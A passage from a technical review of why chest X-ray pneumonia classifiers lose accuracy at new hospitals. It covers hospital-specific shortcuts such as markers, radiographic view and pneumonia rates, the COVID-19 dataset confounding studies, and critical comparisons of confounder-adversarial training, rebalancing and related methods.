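Raising the contrast of a test image imitates a different machine, but a new hospital also has different patients, a different rate of pneumonia and different people writing the reports. These changes affect a classifier differently, so a method that protects against one may not protect against another. Differences between hospitals can also create shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease.

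### Four kinds of hospital shift

Radiographs look different when hospitals use different detectors, exposure settings or software, and they can also vary within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that the inpatient wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air appeared white instead of black.

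A patient's chance of having pneumonia, before anyone looks at the image, depends on how common pneumonia is at the hospital. The odds that an image had the pneumonia label were about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. Suppose that images with pneumonia look the same at both hospitals, that images without it do too, and that a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities at Mount Sinai. By Bayes' rule, an NIH radiograph that scores 0.50 would then have only a 2.3% chance of showing pneumonia. A change in frequency alone therefore makes the scores poorly calibrated, but it doesn't change the AUC because the images are still ranked in the same order.

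Patient mix affects which images the classifier has to tell apart. Most Mount Sinai radiographs were portable scans of inpatients, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Oedema, which can look like pneumonia, was labelled on 16.9% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of Indiana images. A classifier could therefore have a lower AUC at Mount Sinai simply because more of the radiographs without pneumonia look like those with it.

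The meaning of the label can change even if the images do not. Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai radiograph as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the NIH and Indiana labels. Labelling software has a similar effect if its errors differ between hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a Boston report that found "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", although the CheXpert software labelled the image as pneumonia.

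These shifts usually occur together and are hard to separate. Zech and colleagues attribute Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate both to sicker patients and to the looser labelling rule, so part of the difference in rates between hospitals comes from what was labelled as pneumonia.

### What a small pixel change can represent

Adversarial training replaces an image *x* with *x* + δ and keeps the same patient and label. Of the four kinds of shift, it can therefore represent only a change in image appearance, and only if that change stays within the budget at every pixel. Han and colleagues trained their networks against changes of about 1.3 grey levels. Inverting the colours changes a pixel from grey level 30 to 225, and even a slightly longer exposure that brightened the whole image by ten levels would exceed that budget.

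A trace left by compression or image processing might be faint enough for adversarial training to stop a network from using it to identify the hospital, but the training might also suppress equally faint signs of pneumonia.

A perturbation of this size cannot turn an adult's chest into a child's, change the share of patients who are ill, or change what a radiologist means by "possible pneumonia". Adversarial training could help against those shifts only indirectly, through the features the network learns.

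### Tests across three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues assembled 158,323 frontal radiographs, of which 112,120 came from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives the networks' AUC for pneumonia on patients who were not in the training data.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
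|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

They compared internal and external tests five times, and the internal AUC was significantly higher in three of the comparisons. In the other two, the external test used the Indiana images, and the network had been trained at a single hospital. The AUC was also lower on the Indiana images, by 0.025 and 0.046, but the confidence intervals suggest that, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, a drop had to be about 0.08 or 0.09 to be significant. The count of three in five therefore depends on the size of the Indiana set as well as the quality of the classifiers.

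The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in AUC, from 0.931 on the pooled images to 0.815 at Indiana (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). Yet it had the highest AUC of the three networks at Indiana, so a hospital there might well have preferred it. It did no worse at Indiana than on new patients from Mount Sinai alone (0.805) or the NIH alone (0.733). The pooled AUC of 0.931 is surprising because it is far above the network's AUC at either hospital that contributed to the pool.

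### Why knowing the hospital produces a high AUC

A program can score well on the pooled images without looking at the lungs. Suppose it gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. Let *a* be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and *b* the share of the other images that do. The program ranks a positive-negative pair correctly if the positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one is from the NIH. If both are from the same hospital, their scores are tied, and the pair counts as half correct:

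AUC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] = (1 + *a* − *b*) / 2

The two hospitals together have 15,868 pneumonia images, of which 14,515 (91.5%) come from Mount Sinai. Of the 138,648 other images, 27,881 (20.1%) come from Mount Sinai. A program that labeled every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia, and no others, would therefore have an AUC of (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2, or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program on their test images, whose make-up differed slightly from that of the whole collection. This is higher than any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

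About a quarter of the pairs in the pooled set contain two images from the same hospital, and the jointly trained network ranked 73% to 81% of those correctly. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly.

Some of that success may be legitimate, since inpatients at Mount Sinai may have had more obvious disease. The networks trained at one hospital give a rough idea of how much, because they never saw the other hospital's images and so could not have learned the difference in pneumonia rates. By the same calculation, they ranked about 79% (NIH) and 89% (Mount Sinai) of the mixed pairs correctly. Much of the rise to 98% probably came from learning which hospital had more pneumonia.

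### Changing how much the hospital reveals

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on other patients from the same cohort and on the Indiana images. The third column shows the result of the formula above for each cohort.

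| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Network, internal AUC | Network, Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as it did internally. The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the higher the internal AUC became, but performance at Indiana did not improve. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of ordinary training sets, because the cohorts had the same size, hospitals and overall pneumonia rate.

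It is less certain that the imbalance made the networks worse at Indiana. The AUC there fell from 0.732 to 0.641 in the most extreme case, but the confidence intervals overlap. The fall was larger for the stronger imbalance in both directions, which is consistent with the imbalance being the cause.

Balancing the pneumonia rates before training would remove this shortcut, but it could require discarding a lot of data. The balanced cohort contained only 1,000 pneumonia patients before it was split into training and test sets. The network trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai training images had about 11,000 pneumonia images, and it reached 0.815 at Indiana despite the imbalance. The extra data may have helped it more than the shortcut harmed it, although the Indiana set is too small to confirm this.

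### How a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the radiograph. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, because its style varied by hospital.

Covering the token would not be enough to hide which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect this is due to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network that recognised with near-perfect accuracy which of four public collections an image came from.

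An easily recognised cue is a strong shortcut only if it also separates positive images from negative ones. Zech and colleagues trained a network that distinguished Mount Sinai's portable inpatient scans from its emergency department scans without error on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. But inpatients accounted for more than 90% of the portable scans both with and without pneumonia, so by the formula above the department alone gives an AUC of only 0.51.

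### COVID-19 images from separate sources

A cue separates positive from negative images perfectly when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. Then *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so knowing the source gives an AUC of 1. Many developers of COVID-19 classifiers created this situation early in the pandemic because they had few COVID-19 radiographs and combined them with older collections.

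DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the practice to see what such a classifier learns. They took 408 COVID-19 images from an online repository of images gathered from publications and websites, and used the NIH images as negatives. A DenseNet-121 trained on this combination did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 others.

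Models trained on the Spanish images also performed much worse on the first dataset. Collecting all the Spanish images in one region had not removed the shortcuts, because the COVID-19 images came from several hospitals and the negatives from only one, and the two groups dated from different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler classifiers did not narrow the gap, so network size was probably not the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so they included patients whose lungs might look normal. This looser definition was probably not the cause either, because the gap remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

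They then altered individual radiographs. Swapping the left-right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one lowered the COVID-19 image's logit by 5.63 and raised the negative image's logit by 13.85. That increase multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn a score of 0.001 into 0.999. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four of these swaps raised the negative image's logit more than the marker did. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the logit by 6.57.

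These edits show directly that the classifier responds to features with no medical meaning. The reported numbers come from single examples, so they do not measure the average size of the effect. A generative network trained to make negative images resemble COVID-19 images also made the lungs more opaque, so the classifier had probably learned some real signs of disease as well.

In *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) found the same problem with ordinary pneumonia. They trained networks to distinguish normal from pneumonia images and varied only the source of each class's images. The table gives the accuracy of a VGG19 on equal numbers of normal and pneumonia images.

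| Normal images | Pneumonia images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.77 |
| Guangzhou | Guangzhou | 0.97 |
| NIH | Guangzhou | 1.00 |
| Guangzhou | NIH | 1.00 |

The Guangzhou patients were children and most of the NIH patients were adults, so the network may have recognised age as well as the style of the images. Either way, perfect accuracy was no evidence that it could recognise pneumonia.

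Kim and colleagues also trained the VGG19 to separate COVID-19 images from normal NIH images, then replaced the normal test images with normal images from Guangzhou. The model still correctly classified 96% of the COVID-19 images, which came from the same source as before, but classified every Guangzhou image as COVID-19.

Careful selection of images can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular cues. Tests with these networks showed that sharpness and contrast could reveal the label in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or patient positioning.

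### Shortcuts that survive an external test

A shortcut lowers external accuracy only if it stops working at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the radiographic view in both of their datasets. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier can use it and still do well externally. They conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This conclusion is harder to establish than the effect of the markers, because a network's ability to recognise sex does not show that the COVID-19 classifier relied on it.

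Treatment can leave similar cues at every hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes chest drains as a typical shortcut for pneumothorax, because doctors insert them to treat it. A classifier that detects drains may do well at any hospital whose test images include treated patients. It would be least useful in an emergency department, where patients with an undiagnosed pneumothorax do not have a drain yet. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might raise the pneumonia score of any image from a portable scanner. Developers who suspect such a cue can try to remove it with confounder-adversarial training.

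Other diseases can also act as shortcuts. A network trained on many findings might raise its pneumonia score because it has detected another finding that often accompanies pneumonia. *RoentMod* (2025) tests for this with a generative model that changes a real radiograph while preserving the patient's anatomy. It concludes that leading classifiers of many findings may depend on such correlations. Training on real and modified images together reduced this dependence. It also improved discrimination for all the findings in internal tests on NIH and MIMIC-CXR and in external tests on PadChest and CheXpert. Weakening the shortcut may have contributed to the external improvement, but the extra images may also have helped in other ways.

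### How much accuracy recent classifiers lose

Estimates of how much performance models typically lose on external data vary widely. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) report a median drop in AUC of only about 0.03 and a drop in specificity of up to 24 percentage points. They also cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC.

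The new review is weak evidence about radiographs because its selection rules excluded them, although its abstract mentions X-rays. All six included studies used CT or MRI, and only four gave an AUC for both tests. Suleman and colleagues write that specificity often fell more than sensitivity, but among the four studies that reported both, specificity rose in two and fell by one point in a third. The 24-point drop comes from a single study of neck fractures, which applied its classifier to older patients.

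Rafferty and Rajan found far larger losses on radiographs. They trained seven kinds of network on each of four collections and tested them on all four, using only PA images so that the networks could not use the view as a shortcut. The table gives the AUC of a DenseNet-161, averaged over six labels, including pneumonia and "no finding".

| Training images | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
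|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Several of these results are no better than guessing, which is hard to explain by hospital shift alone. The labels include an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, which are often easy to see, and the same software labelled CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For training on MIMIC-CXR and testing on PadChest, the AUC ranged from 0.485 to 0.860 across networks. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network with a single random seed, so chance may explain part of this range, and a technical mismatch between the collections could explain some of the worst results. The table is good evidence that external accuracy can collapse, but a poor guide to how much a well-tested pneumonia classifier would lose.

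Neo (2026), in *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection*, studied pneumonia alone. A ResNet-18 trained on PneumoniaMNIST had an AUC of 0.974 on that dataset's test images, 0.955 on the Guangzhou set and 0.746 on 1,000 RSNA images. Neo calls the last two datasets external, but acknowledges that the Guangzhou set has the same source as PneumoniaMNIST. PneumoniaMNIST is a lower-resolution copy of the Guangzhou set, so the second test used the same radiographs at a higher resolution. It measured the effect of a change in appearance, and its AUC may be too high if it included images that the network had trained on.

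The RSNA test was external, and the AUC loss of 0.228 was twelve times as large. Neo's use of equal numbers of pneumonia and normal images cannot explain a drop in AUC. The patients were mostly adults instead of young children, the machines were different, and the labels came from radiologists who marked opacities. The network had also trained on enlarged 28 × 28 images and now received much sharper ones. Retraining only its last layer on 400 RSNA images raised the AUC to just 0.763. This suggests the features it had learned in Guangzhou were a poor fit for the RSNA images, since a new last layer can only reweight them.

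Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) adapted six foundation models and two ordinary convolutional networks to adult radiographs from VinDr-CXR, then tested them on children's radiographs from PediCXR. Foundation models are large networks that are first trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to many tasks. The AUC in the table is an average over five labels, including pneumonia and tuberculosis.

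| Network | Last layer trained, adults | Last layer trained, children | Whole network trained, adults | Whole network trained, children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.884 | 0.664 |
| DINOv2 | 0.834 | 0.572 | 0.847 | 0.711 |
| BioViL-T | 0.807 | 0.392 | 0.879 | 0.682 |
| MedCLIP | 0.920 | 0.793 | 0.924 | 0.765 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.923 | 0.792 | 0.932 | 0.788 |

All eight networks scored at least 0.10 lower on children, however much of each network Inácio and colleagues retrained. RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on chest radiographs, was the most stable. DINOv2, which has the same design and size but was pretrained on everyday photographs, lost twice as much when only the last layer was trained. However, BioViL-T was also pretrained on radiographs and still fell below chance, so such pretraining is not enough by itself.

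Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of age from other differences between the two datasets. For example, an adult training image counted as positive if any of three radiologists reported the disease, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's image. Some diseases were also so rare in the children that their AUCs are unreliable, and the average gives these AUCs the same weight as pneumonia's.

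They cite two earlier studies that bear more directly on pneumonia and disease recognition in children. In one, the AUC of a pneumonia classifier trained on adults fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in children. In the other, adapting a network with unlabelled images of children raised its AUC on them from 0.893 to 0.963. This suggests that developers can recover part of the loss without asking a radiologist to label images at the new site.

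## Training against an adversary that guesses the confounder

Developers also use the word "adversarial" for a method that alters no pixels. In confounder-adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict a confounder, such as the radiographic view, from the classifier's output. The classifier is trained to detect pneumonia while keeping information about the confounder out of that output as far as possible. This is meant to stop the classifier from using the confounder as a shortcut, not to protect it against tampered images.

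Results for one of these two methods are not evidence for the other, because the methods train a classifier to do different things. Training on worst-case perturbations teaches it to give an image roughly the same score when the pixels change by a grey level or two. Confounder-adversarial training teaches it to give AP images, as a group, the same distribution of scores as PA images. A classifier that tolerates small pixel changes can still respond to the word "PORTABLE" in large white letters, and one whose scores reveal nothing about the view may still fail under a few steps of PGD.

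### Two routes from pneumonia to the image

Janizek and colleagues base their method on a causal graph in which pneumonia affects the radiograph by two routes. First, it changes the lungs, and those changes appear in the image. Second, it causes symptoms that influence which department treats the patient, which scanner the staff use and therefore whether the view is AP or PA. The view affects the appearance of the whole image. Infected lungs look much the same everywhere, but the second route depends on how a hospital organises its work. The view therefore carries real information about the disease, but the link between them may not hold at another hospital. Since pneumonia influences the view in this graph, a statistician would call the view a mediator rather than a confounder.

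The association between view and pneumonia can reverse, as it did between the Stanford and RSNA images. At Stanford, the odds of pneumonia were 1.9 times as high for a PA image as for an AP image (3.9% against 2.1%), but in the RSNA set they were about six times as high for an AP image as for a PA image (41% against 10%). A program that used only the view, and scored every PA image higher than every AP image, would have an AUC of about 0.55 at Stanford and 0.29 on the RSNA set.

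A real classifier would combine the view with lung signs. Suppose the lung signs alone give an AUC of 0.75, the logits are normally distributed, and the view is unrelated to the lung signs among patients with the same label. Adding the view, weighted optimally for Stanford, would raise the AUC there to about 0.76. At a hospital with the RSNA pattern, the same classifier's AUC would be about 0.68. Giving up a real association therefore lowers the internal AUC, but in this example it prevents a loss elsewhere roughly ten times as large.

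### The classifier and the network that reads its score

The method comes from particle physics. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, wanted to classify the debris of particle collisions without letting the score depend on conditions that physicists could not know exactly. Their objective is

min_f max_r [ *L*_f − λ*L*_r ]

Here *L*_f is the classifier's ordinary loss and *L*_r is the adversary's loss when it predicts the confounder from the classifier's score. The adversary *r* maximises the expression by predicting the confounder accurately, which makes *L*_r small. The classifier *f* minimises it by labelling images correctly and by producing scores that make the adversary's predictions worse. The weight λ sets how much accuracy to trade for independence from the confounder.

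Janizek and colleagues first trained a DenseNet-121 on the 13 CheXpert findings in the usual way. They then held it fixed and trained the adversary, a small network with three hidden layers of 32 units, for one pass through the data. The adversary's only input is the pneumonia score, from which it estimates the probability that the image is AP.

After that, the two networks trained in turn, each while the other stayed fixed. The adversary trained for a full pass through the data, and then the classifier trained on a single batch. This schedule keeps the adversary close to its best performance. An outdated adversary could fail to predict the view just because the classifier had changed how its score encodes it, even if the information was still there. The schedule also requires scoring all the training images again before each update of the classifier.

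The adversary received only the pneumonia score, so the other 12 findings could still depend on the view. Louppe and colleagues point out that controlling this single output is enough, without removing the confounder from the network's internal layers. Using a single output also makes the result easier to check, because even a small network can learn nearly any relation between one number and the view. If that network can't predict the view from the score, the score probably contains very little information about the view.

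Janizek and colleagues set λ to 1 for every model, which gives the two losses the same coefficient even though their ranges differ. The pneumonia rates imply that about 83% of Stanford's frontal images are AP, so an adversary that learns nothing from the score has a loss of about 0.45. One that always predicts the view correctly has a loss of 0. Hiding the view can therefore improve the classifier's objective by up to 0.45, compared with at most 0.11 for recognising pneumonia. As with a large β in TRADES, the risk is that the classifier gives every image the same score. Results for several values of λ would have shown how much internal accuracy falls as the score becomes more independent of the view.

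### Results at Stanford and in Boston

Janizek and colleagues trained on frontal CheXpert images from Stanford and tested on MIMIC-CXR images from Boston. The original CheXpert test set had only eight frontal images with pneumonia, so they moved another 92 into it. They also tried three older ways of controlling for the view. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the pneumonia AUC over three rounds of training.

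| Method | Internal (CheXpert) | External (MIMIC-CXR) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 ± 0.016 | 0.703 ± 0.016 |
| Confounder-adversarial training | 0.747 ± 0.013 | 0.739 ± 0.001 |
| View as an extra input | 0.793 ± 0.008 | 0.715 ± 0.016 |
| Matching | 0.684 ± 0.036 | 0.689 ± 0.024 |
| Weighting | 0.685 ± 0.049 | 0.648 ± 0.038 |

The adversary lowered the internal AUC by 0.044 and raised the external AUC by 0.036. A developer with only the internal test would have rejected the network that did better in Boston. The external gain is more than twice the ordinary network's standard deviation. This is encouraging, but three rounds of training are few.

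The drop in internal AUC is larger than the 0.01 or so that the rough calculation above attributed to the view. Chance may account for some of it. The standard deviations in the table measure variation between rounds of training, but not variation from the choice of test patients. With only 100 pneumonia images, the choice of patients adds a standard error of about 0.03 to each internal AUC, though part of this cancels when comparing the two networks because both were tested on the same images. The adversary may also have suppressed real signs of disease that differ between AP and PA images.

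The older methods did worse externally, but two of these comparisons are suspect. For matching, Janizek and colleagues deleted 77,117 AP images, 40% of the frontal radiographs, until pneumonia was equally common in both views. Losing so much data could explain part of the poor result. Weighting keeps all the data and changes how often the program draws each image. Under their formula, the program should draw PA images with pneumonia 38% less often and AP images with pneumonia 14% more often, and change the frequency of all other images by less than 2%. Such a mild adjustment seems unlikely to lower the internal AUC from 0.791 to 0.685. A problem in training seems a more likely cause than the loss of information about the view, so the table does not show that an adversary is better than well-executed rebalancing.

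Supplying the view as an extra input failed for a clearer reason. Janizek and colleagues fed the view into the network's last layer during training, then replaced that input with its average value when testing in Boston. But the network could still recognise the view from the pixels, and nothing discouraged it from doing so.

### Evidence that the network used the view

Janizek and colleagues trained networks that identified the view from radiographs with an AUC of 1.0 and the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.9997. To see whether the ordinary pneumonia classifier used this information, they tried to predict both from its score. The score predicted the view but not the sex, which makes sense because pneumonia was almost equally common in men (2.39%) and women (2.42%). After confounder-adversarial training, the score no longer predicted the view either.

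They tested the connection more directly by adapting Zech and colleagues' cohort experiment, replacing the two hospitals with the two views. They trained an ordinary classifier on each of four sets of 20,000 CheXpert images.

| Pneumonia cases, PA to AP | AUC for guessing the view from the score | AUC for pneumonia on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.496 | 0.651 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.756 | 0.624 |
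| 10 to 1 | 0.918 | 0.585 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.944 | 0.575 |

In the balanced set, where the view did not predict pneumonia, the pneumonia score was unrelated to the view. The score could have varied with the view even if the network did not use it as a shortcut, because AP patients are often sicker and other diseases can raise a pneumonia score. The balanced set shows no sign of this effect, so the other networks probably did use the view as a shortcut. Their accuracy in Boston fell as the association between view and pneumonia became stronger, although the table gives only one result per set and no margin of error.

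As with the hospitals, balancing removed the shortcut but also most of the data. The network trained on the balanced set scored 0.651 in Boston, while the one trained on all the images scored 0.703. Training against an adversary is attractive because it lets developers keep every image.

The method can also be used with confounders such as age that have no natural groups to balance, by having the adversary predict a number instead of a category. Janizek and colleagues tried this with age, and the external AUC was 0.695, slightly below the 0.703 of ordinary training. They had not expected an improvement, since they saw no reason for the relation between age and pneumonia to differ between the hospitals. The result suggests that the benefit of controlling for view did not come simply from having an adversary, and that developers need to choose the right confounder.

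Janizek and colleagues chose the view partly because CheXpert records it for every image. The make of the scanner, the department or the style of a metal marker could be just as important, but the adversary cannot be trained to predict an unrecorded variable. MIMIC-CXR did not include view labels at the time, so they could not check whether the association between view and pneumonia was weaker or reversed in Boston. Their explanation for the improvement is plausible but rests on one external dataset, labelled by the same software as CheXpert.

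### When AP patients really are sicker

The adversary can also penalize a classifier for correct predictions. It trains on images with and without pneumonia together, so the classifier has to give AP and PA images the same distribution of scores even if one group has more disease. This matters little at Stanford, where the adversary could predict the view from a perfect classifier's outputs with an AUC of only 0.51. With the RSNA disease rates, it could reach 0.65, and the training objective would penalize the classifier for that.

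Suppose a hospital has 1,000 AP images, 410 of them with pneumonia, and 1,000 PA images, 100 of them with pneumonia. A perfect classifier flags 410 AP images and 100 PA images. A classifier that must flag the same total, but equal numbers from each group, flags 255 of each. It misses at least 155 patients with pneumonia in the AP group, whose patients are more likely to be seriously ill, and wrongly flags at least 155 PA patients without pneumonia.

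Louppe and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this problem by training the adversary only on images with the same label, for example those without pneumonia. A perfect classifier gives all these images the same score, so the adversary can't use the scores to guess the view. This variant would suit a hospital where AP patients are much sicker, but Janizek and colleagues trained their adversary on all images.

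### Adversaries that guess the hospital

In domain-adversarial training, an older, related method, the adversary guesses which hospital an image came from. It usually takes the network's internal features as input instead of the final score. Developers train the classifier on labelled images from their own hospital and unlabelled images from the hospital that will use it. The classifier has to learn features that help detect pneumonia but look alike at both hospitals.

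Domain-adversarial training doesn't require anyone to name the confounder, since any difference between the hospitals can help the adversary. But developers need images from each new hospital and have to train again for each one. Janizek and colleagues instead use knowledge of how hospitals work to choose a variable in advance, and need no images from the target hospital. The problem with the sick AP patients also occurs in domain-adversarial training, on a larger scale. If a third of the images at one hospital show pneumonia and only 1% at another, features with the same distribution at both cannot fully reflect the disease.

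Developers with data from several hospitals can train a network to produce similar features across them, in the hope that those features will also work at a new hospital. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary training with seven methods for finding patterns that hold across hospitals. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and tested on PadChest, from Spain. One of the seven methods, CORAL, penalises differences between hospitals in the mean and covariance of the network's features. Its aim is similar to that of a domain-adversarial network, which the study did not include.

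For pneumonia, CORAL had an AUC of 0.756 in Spain, compared with 0.718 for ordinary training. This gain of 0.038 is close to the one Janizek and colleagues found, but the ordinary result varied so much between repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.053) that chance could explain it. Averaged over eight findings, CORAL did slightly worse than ordinary training (0.855 compared with 0.862). Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method consistently beat ordinary training on radiographs. A network trained on PadChest itself reached 0.841 for pneumonia, far higher than any of the methods, so a hospital with enough labelled images may do better to train on those.

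### An adversary compared with rebalancing

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested an adversary under harder conditions, with sex as the confounder and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) as the finding. They selected CheXpert images so that 95% of the training images showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. They tested on the original test images, on a selection in which sex and effusion were unrelated, and on one in which the association was reversed.

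The adversary read four internal features instead of the final score. Rebalancing sampled rare combinations, such as women with an effusion, more often. Another method, distance correlation, splits the features into one group for the disease and one for sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between the two groups. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover sex from the features for effusion, where 50% is chance.

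| Method | AUC, original test | AUC, no association | AUC, reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversary and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

The adversary helped, but simple rebalancing helped much more, and adding an adversary to rebalancing made the results worse. This is the opposite of what Janizek and colleagues found, and it supports the suspicion that their weighted and matched networks represented rebalancing poorly. Rebalancing also trained in 2 minutes, compared with 19 for the adversary.

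The adversary also left much of the information about sex in the features. Features are harder to check than a single score, because an adversary may fail to find information that another method can still extract. But a network does not necessarily rely on all the information its features contain. Sex was almost as easy to recover after rebalancing as after adversarial training, yet the rebalanced network did far better when the association reversed, so it evidently relied on sex much less.

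The experiment does not settle which method is better for pneumonia. Its association between sex and effusion was far stronger than the one between view and pneumonia at Stanford, and Müller and Berens report that the adversary worked less well when the association was very strong, though it improved on ordinary training at more moderate levels. All the images came from Stanford, so the reversed test represents only one of the changes a new hospital might bring. Müller and Berens also warn that a network may switch to another shortcut when developers remove the one they know about.

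### Steering the network towards the lungs

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that tries to avoid naming the shortcut. It is meant to make the classifier rely on the lungs and ignore borders, text and other surroundings. The paper calls reliance on these surroundings framing sensitivity. The second network receives either a lung mask, which marks the lungs in white on black, or a heatmap of the regions that support the classifier's answer. It learns to tell the two apart rather than to guess a confounder.

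The classifier learns to produce heatmaps that the second network classifies as masks. Its loss is the ordinary classification loss plus 0.5 times a penalty that grows when the second network correctly identifies a heatmap. Training alternates between the two networks with each batch of images. Developers discard the second network after training, so a hospital needs no masks and the classifier runs as fast as before.

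Batchuluun and colleagues used a public collection of 21,165 images in four classes: COVID-19, other lung opacity, viral pneumonia and normal. With a DenseNet-121, the method raised the F1 score from 0.898 to 0.926 and reduced the share of the heatmap outside the lungs from 32.5% to 27.0%. The share of predictions that changed when they rotated the image fell from 11.8% to 9.8%. The method also raised the F1 scores of eight other networks by 0.020 to 0.032. For viral pneumonia, the DenseNet-121's false alarms fell from 99 to 48, but its missed cases rose from 19 to 23 out of 500.

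These F1 scores may be too high for all the networks. Batchuluun and colleagues brought each class to 5,000 images by adding flipped, rotated, brightened and blurred copies before they split the data into training and test halves. Viral pneumonia had only 1,345 originals, so nearly three quarters of its images were copies. Unless all versions of an image stayed in the same half, the networks were tested on altered versions of their training images.

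Batchuluun and colleagues tested only on this collection and list the lack of external validation as a limitation. The smaller share of the heatmap outside the lungs is also weak evidence, because the training rewarded the network for reducing that share.

Even a heatmap confined to the lungs would not rule out a shortcut. Each point on it summarises a large part of the radiograph, so a marker in the corner can influence a point inside the lungs. Janizek and colleagues also found that the pixels that reveal the view are spread across the image, including the lung fields. A lung mask can therefore discourage a network from using the word "PORTABLE", but cannot hide whether the radiograph is AP or PA.

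## Whether robustness to perturbation carries over to new hospitals

Unlike confounder-adversarial training, adversarial training doesn't require developers to name the shortcut in advance, so it would be very useful if the robustness it gives also held at an unfamiliar hospital. The argument that it does rests on three premises:

1. Classifiers use patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can destroy.
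2. Adversarial training removes their reliance on these patterns.
3. These fragile patterns are the ones that fail at a new hospital.

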